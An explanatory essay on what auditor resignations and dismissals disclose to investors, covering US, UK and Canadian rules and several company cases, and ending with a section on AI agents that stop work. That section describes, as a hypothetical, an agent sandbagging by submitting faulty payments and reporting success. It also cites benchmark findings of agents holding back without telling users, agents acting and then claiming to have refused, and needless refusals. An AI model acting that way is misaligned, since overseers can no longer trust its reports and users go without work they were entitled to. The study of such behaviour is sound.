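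*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reproduces two filings that use similar wording for different kinds of auditor change. In July 2016 American Electric Power, a large utility, replaced Deloitte with PricewaterhouseCoopers after inviting several firms to bid. Deloitte was to finish that year's audit first. In June 2015 Skoda Minotti resigned as auditor of a company called Abakan, which took a month to hire another firm. Both companies reported no disagreements and no reportable events, citing the same paragraphs of Item 304.

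Abakan gave no reason for the resignation, but the timing hints at a dispute. Skoda left on 22 June, after Abakan's fiscal year had ended on 31 May but before Skoda had finished that year's audit. The filing also stated that Skoda's earlier reports "were qualified by Skoda's assumption" that Abakan would continue as a going concern. Auditors normally add a going-concern paragraph because they doubt that the company will survive, so "assumption" probably understates Skoda's concern. None of this proves that there was a dispute, and Skoda might have left because it worried about its fees.

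Companies can write informative filings when they want to. The data firm Audit Analytics called a filing by Advanced Emissions Solutions "remarkable" for its discussion of the events around the resignation of the company's auditor. The company had earlier disclosed a material weakness in how it recorded revenue.

### Do disclosed disputes predict trouble?

Jeffrey Burks of the University of Notre Dame and Jennifer Stevens of Ohio University tested whether investors can learn anything from the disputes that companies disclose. Roddel reported in 2021 that they examined about 1,400 auditor dismissals to see which companies later restated their accounts. Disclosed disagreements and other auditor concerns did not systematically predict restatements. According to the abstract, which Marsh reprinted in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, they didn't help predict delistings either. Burks thinks companies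 disclose such concerns too rarely and inconsistently for the disclosures to predict anything.

When most disputes go unreported, a company's statement that it had no disagreements with its auditor gives investors little information about the risk of a restatement. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,400 auditor dismissals follow a serious dispute, and that 20% of those companies later restate their accounts, compared with 6% of the other 1,200. The overall rate is then 8%. If only 20 of the 200 disclose their dispute, about 108 of the 1,380 companies that report none will restate, or 7.8%. A statement of no disagreements should therefore lower an investor's estimate only from 8% to 7.8%.

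In this example a disclosed dispute is still a strong warning, since 20% of the companies that disclose one later restate. But that is only four companies out of 20, and we would expect one or two among any 20 that changed auditors. A researcher could easily miss that difference, so Burks and Stevens' result doesn't show that disclosed disputes are harmless. The result may also have a less worrying explanation. A disagreement counts even if the auditor won, and a company that corrected its figures before publishing them has less to restate.

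Their evidence on timing is stronger. Dismissals in the third or fourth quarter of the fiscal year, or during the audit work after year-end, raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40%. Yet late dismissals did not come with more disclosed disputes than early ones, as would be expected if the extra restatements came from disputes and companies reported disputes faithfully.

Kim and colleagues, whose study also included resignations, found, even more oddly, that adverse disclosures became steadily rarer as audit risk rose. Risk was lowest for auditor changes in the first three quarters, higher in the fourth and highest during the year-end audit. Disclosures may have fallen partly because an auditor that leaves halfway through an audit hasn't reached its conclusions or told the company about them. But Item 304 is also supposed to cover unfinished inquiries if the auditor has raised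 them.

### How a dispute stays out of the filing

The company writes the account of its auditor's departure, so it can choose which true statements to emphasise and add a denial that outsiders can't check. Suffolk Bancorp dismissed Grant Thornton in January 2012, after the fiscal year ended but before the auditor had reported on it. According to Kim and colleagues, the bank disclosed a disagreement over how to calculate part of its allowance for bad loans, but said this wasn't why it had dismissed the firm. That may have been true, but investors had only the bank's word for it, and the rules didn't require the bank to give the real reason.

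The definition of a disagreement also leaves room for argument. Abakan's filing, like many others, denied only disagreements serious enough to meet the SEC's test. A company can say this after months of disputes if it believes none of them was serious enough. The auditor may agree, or may not think the point worth contesting.

When the software company Computer Associates dismissed Ernst & Young in 1999, it told investors that there had been no accounting disagreement and no reportable event. A few years later, the SEC and the Justice Department, which were pursuing the company's officials, claimed that the company had fired the auditor in retaliation for making it disclose details of executives' pay that it wanted to keep quiet. A New York Times article quoted by the Council of Institutional Investors suggested that the filing may still have complied with the rules, because the company had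 made the disclosure and no dispute remained.

That reasoning is doubtful, since Item 304 covers settled disagreements. A better defence would be that the dispute didn't concern the financial statements, or that Ernst & Young wouldn't have mentioned it in the audit report. Either claim would be hard to disprove, which makes a misleading Item 4.01 filing hard to punish.

A company can dismiss an auditor that is about to resign. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* contrasts this with an auditor that resigns but gives the client enough notice to find a successor. The first case may be a much worse sign, but only the second is reported as a resignation. Investors who treat resignations as warnings would then worry about the wrong company. Scholz suspected that some dismissals preempted resignations, but nobody can count these from the filings.

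The auditor could use its letter to the SEC to correct a misleading company filing, but it has little to gain. It is losing the client anyway, and an objection could lead to a lawsuit. If it writes that it no longer trusts management, shareholders may ask why it approved last year's accounts. It may also worry that other companies will hesitate to hire a firm that publicly criticised a former client. Calderon and colleagues concluded that neither auditors nor clients seem to take the disclosure requirements seriously. Their sample is consistent with these motives, though some of the auditors may have had no complaint.

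### Clues that are harder to word away

A company has more freedom over the wording of its filing than over the date. Burks and Stevens argue that a late dismissal is suspicious because companies nearly always choose their auditor early in the fiscal year, soon after filing the previous year's accounts. A company that dismisses its auditor in October has usually changed its mind within a few months, and a developing dispute is an obvious reason to do so.

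The 40% increase is useful but modest. If 7% of companies restate after an early dismissal, about 10% do so after a late one, so roughly nine in ten late dismissals are not followed by a restatement. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size, because an earlier version of the study found larger effects. Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, reported that in that version a dismissal after the second quarter doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and quadrupled the odds of a material weakness.

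Late changes could also lead to restatements because the new auditor has too little time to learn the business and misses errors. Earlier researchers favoured this explanation, but Burks and Stevens' analyses instead supported undisclosed conflicts with the old auditor, and the timing pattern persisted when they controlled for the problems companies had disclosed. Kim and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a company may sincerely believe it knows its affairs better than the auditor does and look for a firm that will understand them. This may explain some late changes, but it probably isn't the usual explanation, because the companies that changed auditors during the audit were riskier and had more restatements afterwards.

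A company with something to hide can't easily avoid a suspicious date for its auditor's departure, because it would have to let the auditor finish the audit, and the auditor might then refuse to give a clean opinion. A company with an ordinary complaint about service can usually wait. The date is therefore useful to investors because an honest company can change it more easily than a dishonest one.

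The second clue is whether the company had a new auditor ready. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* treated a change as a double filing if the old auditor left and the new one started on different dates. The median gap was 14 days, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 43. The study gives the totals for resignations and double filings and the correlation between them (0.36), which together imply roughly this breakdown of its 3,186 auditor changes:

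| | New auditor on the same date | Gap before the new auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | 290 | 430 | 724 |
| Dismissal | 1,950 | 510 | 2,462 |
| Total | 2,242 | 944 | 3,186 |

About 60% of resignations left the company without an auditor for a time, compared with 21% of dismissals. Only resignations that left a gap were associated with bad scores for manipulation and bankruptcy risk. Dismissals that left a gap looked no worse than other auditor changes.

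The combination may be the most revealing because the company has the least control over it. A company that plans to dismiss its auditor can secretly choose a replacement first, and one whose auditor gives notice has time to look for one. If the auditor leaves without warning, the company has four business days to find a successor before it must file, and any firm it approaches has to question the old auditor before accepting.

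These results give little support to the idea that disguised resignations are common. If many companies with manipulated accounts were hurriedly dismissing auditors that were about to resign, the 510 dismissals with a gap between auditors should have looked worse than they did. But such companies may line up a replacement first, and the manipulation formula is too crude to settle the matter. The study also counted a gap of only a day or two as a double filing, even if the company reported everything on one form, and a gap that short could be an administrative detail.

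### Would compulsory reasons help?

Reformers have mostly wanted to make companies explain why they change auditors. In 2008, the Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC to require a plain-English explanation for every change. It argued that investors would be less likely to misread harmless changes, and that audit firms would learn why clients leave and compete harder to keep them. Grant Thornton, an audit firm that could gain if companies felt freer to leave its larger rivals, also wanted companies to be required to give reasons. So did Greg Jonas of the credit-rating agency Moody's, whom Fusco quotes.

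If every company had to publish its reason for dismissing an auditor, the result might be more boilerplate. The SEC has rewritten its disclosure rules several times to get franker filings, and Burks and Stevens' results suggest that it hasn't succeeded. Hundreds of companies a year might give the vague reason that was most common in the GAO's survey, a better working relationship. The auditor could do little to correct this, because it can confirm what it told the company but not why the company dismissed it.

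Requiring companies to give a reason for changing auditors could still be useful if readers could check it. US companies publish what they pay their auditors, so if a company says it switched for lower fees, readers can see whether its fees fell. They have no similar way to check "a better working relationship". The SEC could therefore offer a short list of specific reasons and ask for a few sentences of explanation. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) makes a similar case for combining fixed and open-ended requirements in disclosure rules generally. Fixed requirements produce answers that investors can compare, while open-ended ones may draw out fuller answers that are harder to compare.

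The SEC is unlikely to add such a requirement soon. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) ordered a review of the whole regulation, including Item 304, and warned against burying shareholders in immaterial information. The Council of Institutional Investors opposes making shorter filings a priority, partly because investors can now use AI to search long ones. That is a fair answer to complaints about length, but AI can't find a reason that the company never wrote down.

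Burks and Stevens prefer two remedies that wouldn't need a new disclosure rule. The first is for the SEC to ask individual companies about their auditor changes in the comment letters its staff send after reviewing filings. These letters and the companies' replies already become public, though they usually cover only the financial statements.

Roddel describes one exception. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor, and the company replied that the auditor had misrepresented its expertise. It also complained that its main contact was "an associate still in school" and that the partner was "vague and unhelpful". Blue Wave had wanted to leave the auditor sooner but felt trapped because it didn't want to file its annual report late.

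This is far more than an ordinary Item 4.01 filing contains, and it includes an innocent explanation for the timing. But it is a single case and gives only the company's account. If the SEC sent the same question to every company, lawyers would soon develop a standard answer. The SEC would probably learn more by writing only to companies where the date is suspicious or there is no successor auditor, and by following up on vague replies.

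The second remedy is for the PCAOB and the SEC to ask about dismissals regularly in their examinations. A PCAOB inspector can read the audit firm's files and compare what the auditor wrote at the time with what the company later told investors. The inspector could also ask whether the firm had already been thinking of resigning, which a pre-emptive dismissal would conceal. Investors might never see the answer, since the PCAOB doesn't normally publish what it learns about a named client. But a finance director who expected a check would have more reason to describe the dispute accurately.

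## What changes when the auditor must report or explain for itself?

A company writes its own Item 4.01 filing, and the auditor can only confirm or dispute it. Other rules require the auditor to give its own account. In the United States, an auditor may have to report an uncorrected illegal act privately to the SEC. In the United Kingdom, a departing auditor has to write a statement that can reach shareholders. The US reports are rare, but many have led to enforcement cases. For decades, auditors disclosed almost nothing in the UK statements, and when an auditor does give a reason, the company may reject it.

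### Reporting an illegal act to the SEC

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It covers any act or omission that breaks a law or a rule with the force of law, so a bribe counts as well as a false invoice. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, the auditor's duties begin when it learns of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts. The steps are:

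1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have happened and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. It tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. It considers whether the company has dealt with the problem. It must report directly to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither senior management nor the board has put things right in time, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or a resignation.
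4. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
5. If no copy arrives in that time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day.

The document in step 3 is a Section 10A report. Suppose the auditor of Larkfield Tools, the invented company from earlier, finds that Larkfield bribed an official to win a large contract and that the directors refuse to act. The auditor gives the board its report on a Monday. Larkfield has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so on Wednesday.

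An auditor can't avoid the last step, sending the report, by resigning. When the rules took effect, Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997) reported the SEC's warning that an auditor that resigns still has to send it. Otherwise, the auditors with the worst news could have kept it to themselves by quitting. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025), a filing about the cost of the rule, describes the auditor's choice as to resign or to send the report, which makes resigning sound like a way to avoid reporting.

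The duty to report to the board depends on what the auditor has concluded, so an auditor that resigns while only suspicious may never reach step 3.

Investors don't see these reports. The SEC keeps them confidential, as it does its investigation files, because they are meant to help it enforce the law. The SEC argues that they still improve public disclosure, since a company is unlikely to publish something that contradicts a report the agency already holds. That seems right about outright contradictions, but a company can still leave things out.

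### Why are there so few reports?

The SEC had received six reports by 14 December 1999, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). The total had reached 29 by 15 May 2003, according to GAO's update, *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). The SEC's 2025 filing gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, which implies a total of roughly 145. In 2021 the agency let its paperwork approval for the rule expire, because a rule that produces fewer than ten reports a year isn't legally a collection of information.

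Auditor changes are far more common. In fiscal 2002 the SEC received about 2,800 filings announcing them, though the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen that year forced many companies to switch.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, told the GAO that low numbers were to be expected. It said managers and directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it, often with lawyers' help, so the auditor doesn't have to report it. SEC officials agreed that this was one reason, but said another was that some auditors decide a report isn't required. The AICPA disagreed with the SEC's other reasons.

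Either side could be right, because the SEC could get the same number of reports whether the rule works very well or badly. Suppose auditors find 100 serious illegal acts in a year. If 95 boards correct the problem when told, the SEC gets five reports. It also gets five if only 50 boards correct the problem and auditors don't report 45 of the other 50 cases.

Enforcement cases give some idea of how often auditors fail to report illegal acts. According to the 2000 study, SEC officials had identified seven cases in which an auditor might have failed to report. They decided that four hadn't required a report and were still pursuing the other three. By May 2003 the agency had brought seven actions against auditors for alleged failures to report. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC. Seven alleged failures is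 a lot compared with 29 reports, especially as the SEC can find a failure only if the illegal act comes to light some other way.

The reports that did arrive were serious. SEC officials told the GAO that they investigate every one. Of the first 29, eight had led to actions against the company, eleven had ended without formal action and ten were still under investigation. The SEC had acted in 42% of the 19 cases it had decided. The proportion of companies with a real problem may be higher, because the SEC sometimes closed a case when the company had gone out of business, had hardly any assets or had fixed the problem. But an enforcement action is only an allegation until it is proved or settled.

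By comparison, about 8% of companies that change auditors announce a Big R restatement within a year. The two figures measure different outcomes, so their ratio means little, but the reports are the stronger evidence of trouble because an auditor files one only after reaching several specific conclusions and giving the company a chance to act.

The rule may have most of its effect when nobody files anything, because an auditor has more leverage when it can tell a finance director, "Correct this or I will have to go to the board, and the board will have to go to the SEC."

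### Telling the SEC that the relationship has ended

A company might try to conceal its auditor's departure by not filing the Form 8-K. In March 1988 Edmund Coulson, the SEC's chief accountant, asked the AICPA to consider requiring departing auditors to tell the SEC if they knew that a company had missed the deadline for that form or for the auditor's letter. In *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, Coulson (1988) told the SEC's chairman how the profession had replied.

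AICPA (1988) replied that auditors should report either every ended relationship or none. It strongly opposed any rule that limited reports to particular circumstances or asked the auditor to characterise them. It argued that checking whether companies had filed on time was the SEC's job, and that the SEC was better equipped for it than hundreds of separate audit firms.

The AICPA also worried about lawsuits. An auditor that filed a report could face a defamation claim from its former client. An auditor that stayed silent because it believed the company had filed could face claims from shareholders who said they had lost money as a result. The AICPA thought nearly all such claims would fail, but that defending against them would be expensive.

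The risk of a lawsuit is a much better argument against giving reasons for a resignation than against giving notice of it. A company would struggle to show that its auditor's departure alone had damaged its reputation, but a lawsuit becomes a real possibility if the auditor adds that it no longer trusts the finance director. The AICPA's preferred rule protected auditors by keeping almost all useful information out of the notice.

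The AICPA's proposal also had a gap, because it would bind only members of its SEC Practice Section, who audited more than 90% of public companies. Coulson preferred a rule for all auditors, because the members made up less than half of the firms practising before the SEC. The firms left out would mostly have been small ones with few public clients.

A notice rule for members followed, and the PCAOB later took it over. Its replacement, PCAOB's *AS 1310* (2024), extends the notice duty to every registered audit firm. AS 1310 was due to take effect in December 2025, but PCAOB (2025) postponed it for a year, along with a new standard on how firms manage the quality of their work. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the last amendments to that quality standard in November 2026 and that it takes effect on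 15 December.

Under AS 1310, the auditor has to act only if the company doesn't file its Form 8-K on time, which is close to what Coulson asked for. The auditor must then write to the company and the SEC by the end of the fifth business day after it determines that the relationship is over. The company has four business days to file, so the auditor can wait to see whether it does and still have a day left.

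The auditor doesn't have to give a reason, so the notice makes a departure harder to hide but doesn't explain it. The GAO found that SEC staff also used notices sent under the older rule to look for clients about which the auditor should have filed a Section 10A report but hadn't.

### The British statement

UK law has required departing auditors to address shareholders and creditors since 1976. Until 2015, an auditor had to disclose any circumstances connected with its departure that it thought shareholders or creditors should know about, or state that there were none.

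Almost all departing auditors stated that there were no circumstances to disclose. *Shareholder involvement* (2005), a report by a working party of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), cites research by Moizer and Porter on 609 auditor changes at listed companies in the 1990s. Auditors disclosed circumstances in seven of them (1.1%). Dunn and colleagues found that share prices fell when auditors resigned, even though very few of the auditors' statements named a problem.

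The next auditors seem not to have believed the statements either. Dunn and Stewart looked at the fees new auditors charged and the reports they issued, and concluded that the new auditors had little confidence in their predecessors' assurances. A new auditor has good reason to form its own view because it will be answerable for the next set of accounts.

The ICAEW's working party couldn't tell how many of the other 602 changes deserved a fuller statement. It blamed the wording of the law, which let the auditor judge what shareholders ought to know, and proposed removing that discretion for auditors of listed companies. It expected this to produce many trivial statements and some useful ones.

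Parliament later did something similar. Since October 2015, the *Companies Act 2006* has required the auditor of a "public interest company" to give a statement of its reasons whenever it leaves. The term covers banks, insurers and companies whose shares trade on a UK regulated market, such as the London Stock Exchange's Main Market. At other companies, the auditor can skip the statement if it leaves at the usual time of year. It can also skip it if all its reasons are on a short list of harmless ones, such as giving up audit work altogether, and there is nothing shareholders or creditors need to know. If it writes a statement but thinks nothing about its departure needs their attention, it must say so in the statement.

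An auditor that resigns must send the statement of its reasons with its resignation and copy it to the audit regulator. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive the accounts, or to ask a court to stop its circulation. If the auditor hears of no court case within 21 days, it has another seven days to file the statement at the public companies register. If the auditor leaves at an unusual time, the company usually has to write to the regulator as well, giving its own view of the reasons or endorsing the auditor's. The regulator can therefore compare the two explanations. An auditor that doesn't comply commits a criminal offence.

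A company can block an auditor's statement only by showing that the auditor is using it "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". The engineering and construction company Jarvis tried this in court in 2000, after its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, resigned and sent a statement of the circumstances. PricewaterhouseCoopers had wanted a higher fee because it thought the way Jarvis recorded income called for extra work.

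According to the ICAEW, Jarvis briefed the press while the case was pending, and the auditor had to keep quiet. Jarvis then dropped the case just before the trial. The judge disapproved of this and ordered Jarvis to pay the auditor's costs on a generous basis. He also thought that a company in this position would need to show that the auditor's motive bordered on dishonesty.

British law largely addresses the AICPA's fear of defamation claims. Since an auditor has a legal duty to make the statement, a former client can't win a defamation claim over it without proving malice. But this protection didn't stop Jarvis from delaying the statement, and the working party thought many auditors might not know how well protected they were.

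The working party preferred the British approach to the American one, which it thought risked becoming a managed, box-ticking exercise. That criticism was fair, but the British results were hardly better, with seven disclosures in 609 auditor changes.

### Three British departures in 2026

On 22 June 2026 Tertiary Minerals' *Change of Auditor* (2026) announced that Crowe had resigned as auditor of the mining explorer twelve days earlier. Crowe confirmed that there were no circumstances that shareholders or creditors needed to know about. The company had already run a tender and had a new firm in place, and it thanked Crowe for its services. The change looks entirely routine, and it shows how little the word "resignation" can mean, since the company had apparently sought a new auditor and Crowe resigned to make way.

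MHA's statement about British & American Investment Trust is odder. MHA resigned on 5 June, about five weeks after the company published its results with a clean opinion, according to the company's *Resignation of Auditor* (2026). MHA said that it had hired an independent expert to check the value of some film rights, and that management "asserted (and has continued to assert)" that this was unnecessary. It had completed the work anyway and found no material misstatement. It then said there were no reasons or matters that shareholders or creditors needed to know about.

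A shareholder could reasonably wonder why, in that case, the auditor had resigned. The likely explanation is that the law treats the auditor's reasons for resigning separately from anything that "needs to be brought to the attention" of shareholders. The auditor of a listed company like this one must give its reasons, and MHA did. But the auditor judges whether anything needs shareholders' attention, and MHA may have thought nothing did, since the value was right. The Act requires the reassuring sentence only at companies that aren't public interest companies, so MHA seems to have volunteered it.

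The reason is more useful than the reassurance because investors learned from it that the film rights had survived an outside check, and that management had resisted the check and was still complaining about it. The company objected that MHA had never told it who the expert was or what method they used. Under US rules, the same dispute might well have counted as a disagreement over the scope of the audit, even though the auditor got its way.

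The dispute at Quantum Data Energy, a small power company on the Main Market, was more serious. Crowe resigned on 28 April 2026, two business days before the company's deadline for publishing its annual accounts. In *Company's Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (2026), Quantum Data Energy called Crowe's reasons "vague and expressed in hedged terms" and rejected them outright. It said that five days earlier the lead partner had been arranging a meeting to finish the audit, and that Crowe had stayed on as auditor of its subsidiaries. It added that Crowe faced fines and court cases.

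The announcement gives the company's opinion of the auditor's reasons but doesn't repeat them, so readers can't judge them for themselves. The company might be right that the reasons were vague. An auditor that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to hedge, and this auditor's client was openly considering its legal options. But a company would complain of vagueness whether the reasons were good or bad, so we learn little about them from the complaint.

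More helpfully, the company reported that its new auditor and the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, had each read Crowe's reasons and the company's reply and cleared the new appointment. Both had seen more than the public. But clearance isn't a finding that Crowe was wrong, and a firm may accept a client because it thinks it can manage the risk.

The resignation hurt Quantum. Quantum Data Energy's *Audit Timeline & Fundraise Update* (2026) explained that the company cancelled the second stage of a fundraising in July because that stage depended on its suspended shares resuming trading by the 15th. The company published audited accounts on 5 August, and Quantum Data Energy's *Restoration of Listing* (2026) announced the end of the suspension on 24 September, nearly five months after Crowe left. The resignation spared investors from relying on accounts that Crowe couldn't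 support if Crowe was right, but if it was wrong, shareholders were badly hurt for a reason they may not have been able to assess.

Crowe wrote for both Tertiary and Quantum within six weeks and didn't use the same wording for each. The law required it to disclose less for Tertiary, whose shares trade on AIM, a junior market that isn't a regulated market under the Act. The difference therefore doesn't show that Crowe only gives reasons when it is worried.

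Canada combines elements of both systems. A company files a "reporting package" containing its own notice and letters from the old and new auditors, who each state whether they agree with the notice. BYT Holdings (2026) announced one on 1 December after its auditor resigned. The notice must also state whether an auditor resigned on its own initiative or at the company's request, which would have resolved the ambiguity at Tertiary Minerals.

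### Deloitte and Longtop

Deloitte's resignation from Longtop Financial Technologies in May 2011 is among the clearest cases. Longtop made software for Chinese banks, and its shares traded in New York. As a foreign company, it didn't have to make an Item 4.01 filing, but it published Deloitte's resignation letter with a Form 6-K, which foreign companies use to report news.

The letter gave three main reasons: false financial records, deliberate interference in the audit and the unlawful detention of Deloitte's files. According to the letter, Deloitte had visited some of Longtop's banks to check the written confirmations it had received earlier. Bank staff told it that some confirmations were false, that deposits differed from the amounts in Longtop's books and that the books left out large loans.

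Deloitte began a second round of checks on 17 May. Deloitte said that within hours Longtop's staff had called banks to deny that Deloitte was the auditor, seized documents at the banks and threatened to stop the audit team from leaving the office with its files. Three days later, Longtop's chairman told a Deloitte partner by telephone that there was "fake cash recorded on the books" because of fake revenue in the past and, when asked who was involved, said "senior management".

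Deloitte asked for an announcement that investors should no longer rely on its earlier audit reports. It also reminded the board of its duties under Section 10A, because the events could be illegal acts. Outsiders could read this kind of warning, which normally goes to the SEC in private.

The letter was convincing because much of it could be checked, such as whether a bank held a particular deposit, and because Deloitte would have ruined itself by inventing conversations with named people. Longtop never produced accounts to show that the letter was wrong. The New York Stock Exchange delisted its shares, and the SEC revoked their registration in December 2011. A US court later ordered the company and its former chief executive to pay shareholders about $882 million, though this was a default judgment because they hadn't defended the case.

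The SEC took much longer to obtain the evidence behind the letter. When it demanded Deloitte's working papers, the firm's Chinese affiliate refused, saying Chinese secrecy law forbade it to hand them over. The SEC went to court in 2011 and dropped the case in 2014, after China's securities regulator had begun supplying documents.

Deloitte was right about the fraud, but late. It had given Longtop clean opinions in earlier years, when at least some of the cash was presumably already missing. The short seller Citron Research had publicly accused the company of fraud about three weeks before the second round of bank checks. The timing suggests that the accusation may have prompted Deloitte to look harder, in which case public information led to what Deloitte learned privately.

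### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Ernst & Young's resignation from the server maker Super Micro Computer is harder to judge. Ernst & Young had replaced Deloitte in 2023 and was working on its first annual audit of the company, for the year to June 2024. Super Micro was already a visibly risky client, having paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle SEC charges that it had recorded revenue too early.

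In July 2024 Ernst & Young raised concerns with Super Micro's audit committee about governance, internal controls and whether the company was communicating openly and completely with the auditor. The board set up a special committee to investigate. In August the short seller Hindenburg Research accused Super Micro of accounting manipulation, and the next day the company announced that its annual report would be late.

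Ernst & Young resigned on 24 October. Super Micro disclosed this on 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. Its filing quoted the resignation letter, in which the auditor wrote that it could no longer rely on representations from management and the audit committee, and was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. This wording is very close to the second reportable event on the SEC's list, except that it also covers the audit committee, whose job is to oversee management for shareholders.

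Super Micro's shares fell by about a third that day, compared with an average of less than 1% for all auditor changes. Part of the fall probably reflected the danger that the company would lose its Nasdaq listing, because its annual report was overdue and it had nobody to audit it.

The company disagreed with the decision to resign and didn't expect to restate its accounts. On 2 December it published the special committee's findings, and its shares rose by more than a quarter. The committee, advised by the law firm Cooley and a firm of forensic accountants, reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. It concluded that the audit committee had acted independently and that the facts didn't support Ernst & Young's stated reasons for resigning. But it also recommended appointing a new chief financial officer and other senior staff, including a chief compliance officer.

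BDO, the new auditor, completed the audit on 25 February 2025. It gave a clean opinion on the accounts, and Super Micro restated nothing. BDO also gave an adverse opinion on internal controls, because the company had several material weaknesses, including poor control over access to its computer systems. In August 2025 Super Micro disclosed in its next annual report that it still hadn't fixed its controls.

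The auditor's early concern about internal controls was correct, but its later statement that it couldn't rely on management and the audit committee is still in dispute. The special committee's report is evidence against that statement, though the board had chosen the committee and had an obvious interest in its conclusion. In the statement's favor, Ernst & Young had heard management's and the audit committee's representations, and it gave up a large client and a fee it could have kept.

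BDO's clean opinion suggests that the accounts were materially right but doesn't prove it, as its clean opinion on First Brands showed. Ernst & Young's refusal to vouch for the accounts was a claim about what it could verify, not a claim that they were wrong. Managers can give an auditor incomplete answers about accounts that turn out to be accurate, and an auditor that has caught them doing so has good reason to leave before finding out whether the accounts are right. The new auditor can then do more work, question different people and reach a clean opinion without contradicting its predecessor.

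A researcher who counted only restatements would record Super Micro as a false alarm, and would have to record Longtop as one too, because Longtop never published corrected accounts.

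## What can outsiders learn today when an AI agent stops work?

When an auditor leaves a US public company, investors learn at least that it left and whether it resigned. AI agents have no equivalent of Item 4.01, so what outsiders learn depends on how the agent stops, whether they can read its messages and logs, and what the surrounding software passes on.

### Five ways to stop

Suppose the agent that pays a building firm's suppliers finds that three of this week's ten invoices are for work that nobody did. It could respond in at least five ways:

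| What the agent does | What the firm sees | What an unpaid supplier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly to process the invoices | The refusal and any reason the agent gives | No payment |
| Asks whether anyone inspected the work | The question | A delay |
| Pays the seven sound invoices and leaves the rest | Seven payments, and a message if the agent sends one | No payment, though other suppliers have their money |
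| Stops without explanation | An unfinished task | No payment |
| Submits payments with errors that the bank will reject, and reports success | A task that looks complete | What looks like a clerical mistake |

An overseer with both the agent's messages and a log of its tool use can usually tell the first four apart. The messages show whether the agent declined or asked a question, and the log shows which payments it made and what it had read beforehand. The fifth, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect because the overseer has to know that the agent could have done better. A supplier has neither the messages nor the log, so it may be unable to tell any of the five from a cash shortage at the firm.

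### Do agents recognise when not to act?

An agent can withdraw only if it notices that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes one sound and the other a task the agent shouldn't carry out. In one flawed task, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it, but the official register gives 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it does the sound task and either openly declines the flawed one or asks for clarification, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

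The 17 models passed 45.7% of the pairs on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Agents were better at acting than at abstaining. They handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly, but only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

These averages give a rough likelihood ratio for an open refusal or a request for clarification. Agents responded in one of these ways to 59.1% of flawed tasks and failed 19.4% of sound ones. Even if all those failures were needless refusals, the ratio would be 59.1 divided by 19.4, or about 3. The same calculation gives at least 6.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.7. An outsider who doesn't know which model an agent uses will struggle to judge how much weight to give its refusal.

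Half the tasks in the test were flawed. If only 1% of an agent's real tasks were flawed, a ratio of 3 would mean a 3% chance that a task it refused was flawed. Most of the flaws in the test were problems like missing details, contradictory instructions and broken tools, which have little to do with law or ethics. Only two of the eight kinds of flaw, high-stakes actions and risks that emerge during the work, come close to the grounds for a withdrawal.

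Liu and colleagues also compared what agents did in the flawed tasks with what they told the user:

| | Declined or asked a question | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Of the agents that held back, 23% didn't tell the user. Of those that reported holding back, about 4% had already acted, and only someone who could compare the message with the tool log would have known. The rates varied by model. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, held back without telling the user in 37.6% of its flawed tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have refused in about 10% of its flawed tasks that involved changing something.

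In some tasks, the flaw came to light only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after receiving evidence of the flaw in a tool's output. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a silent agent found no problems, just as investors can't infer much when a company reports no warnings from its auditor.

The test scored whether agents went ahead, not how well they worked, so it doesn't measure sandbagging. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at abstaining than earlier ones.

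### When a system asks agents to leave

Sometimes the counterparty supplies the reason for stopping. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents working credentials for a server and the harmless job of checking how much disk space was free. When an agent connected, it received a notice that the server was off limits to automated systems, with a request to disconnect and tell its principal.

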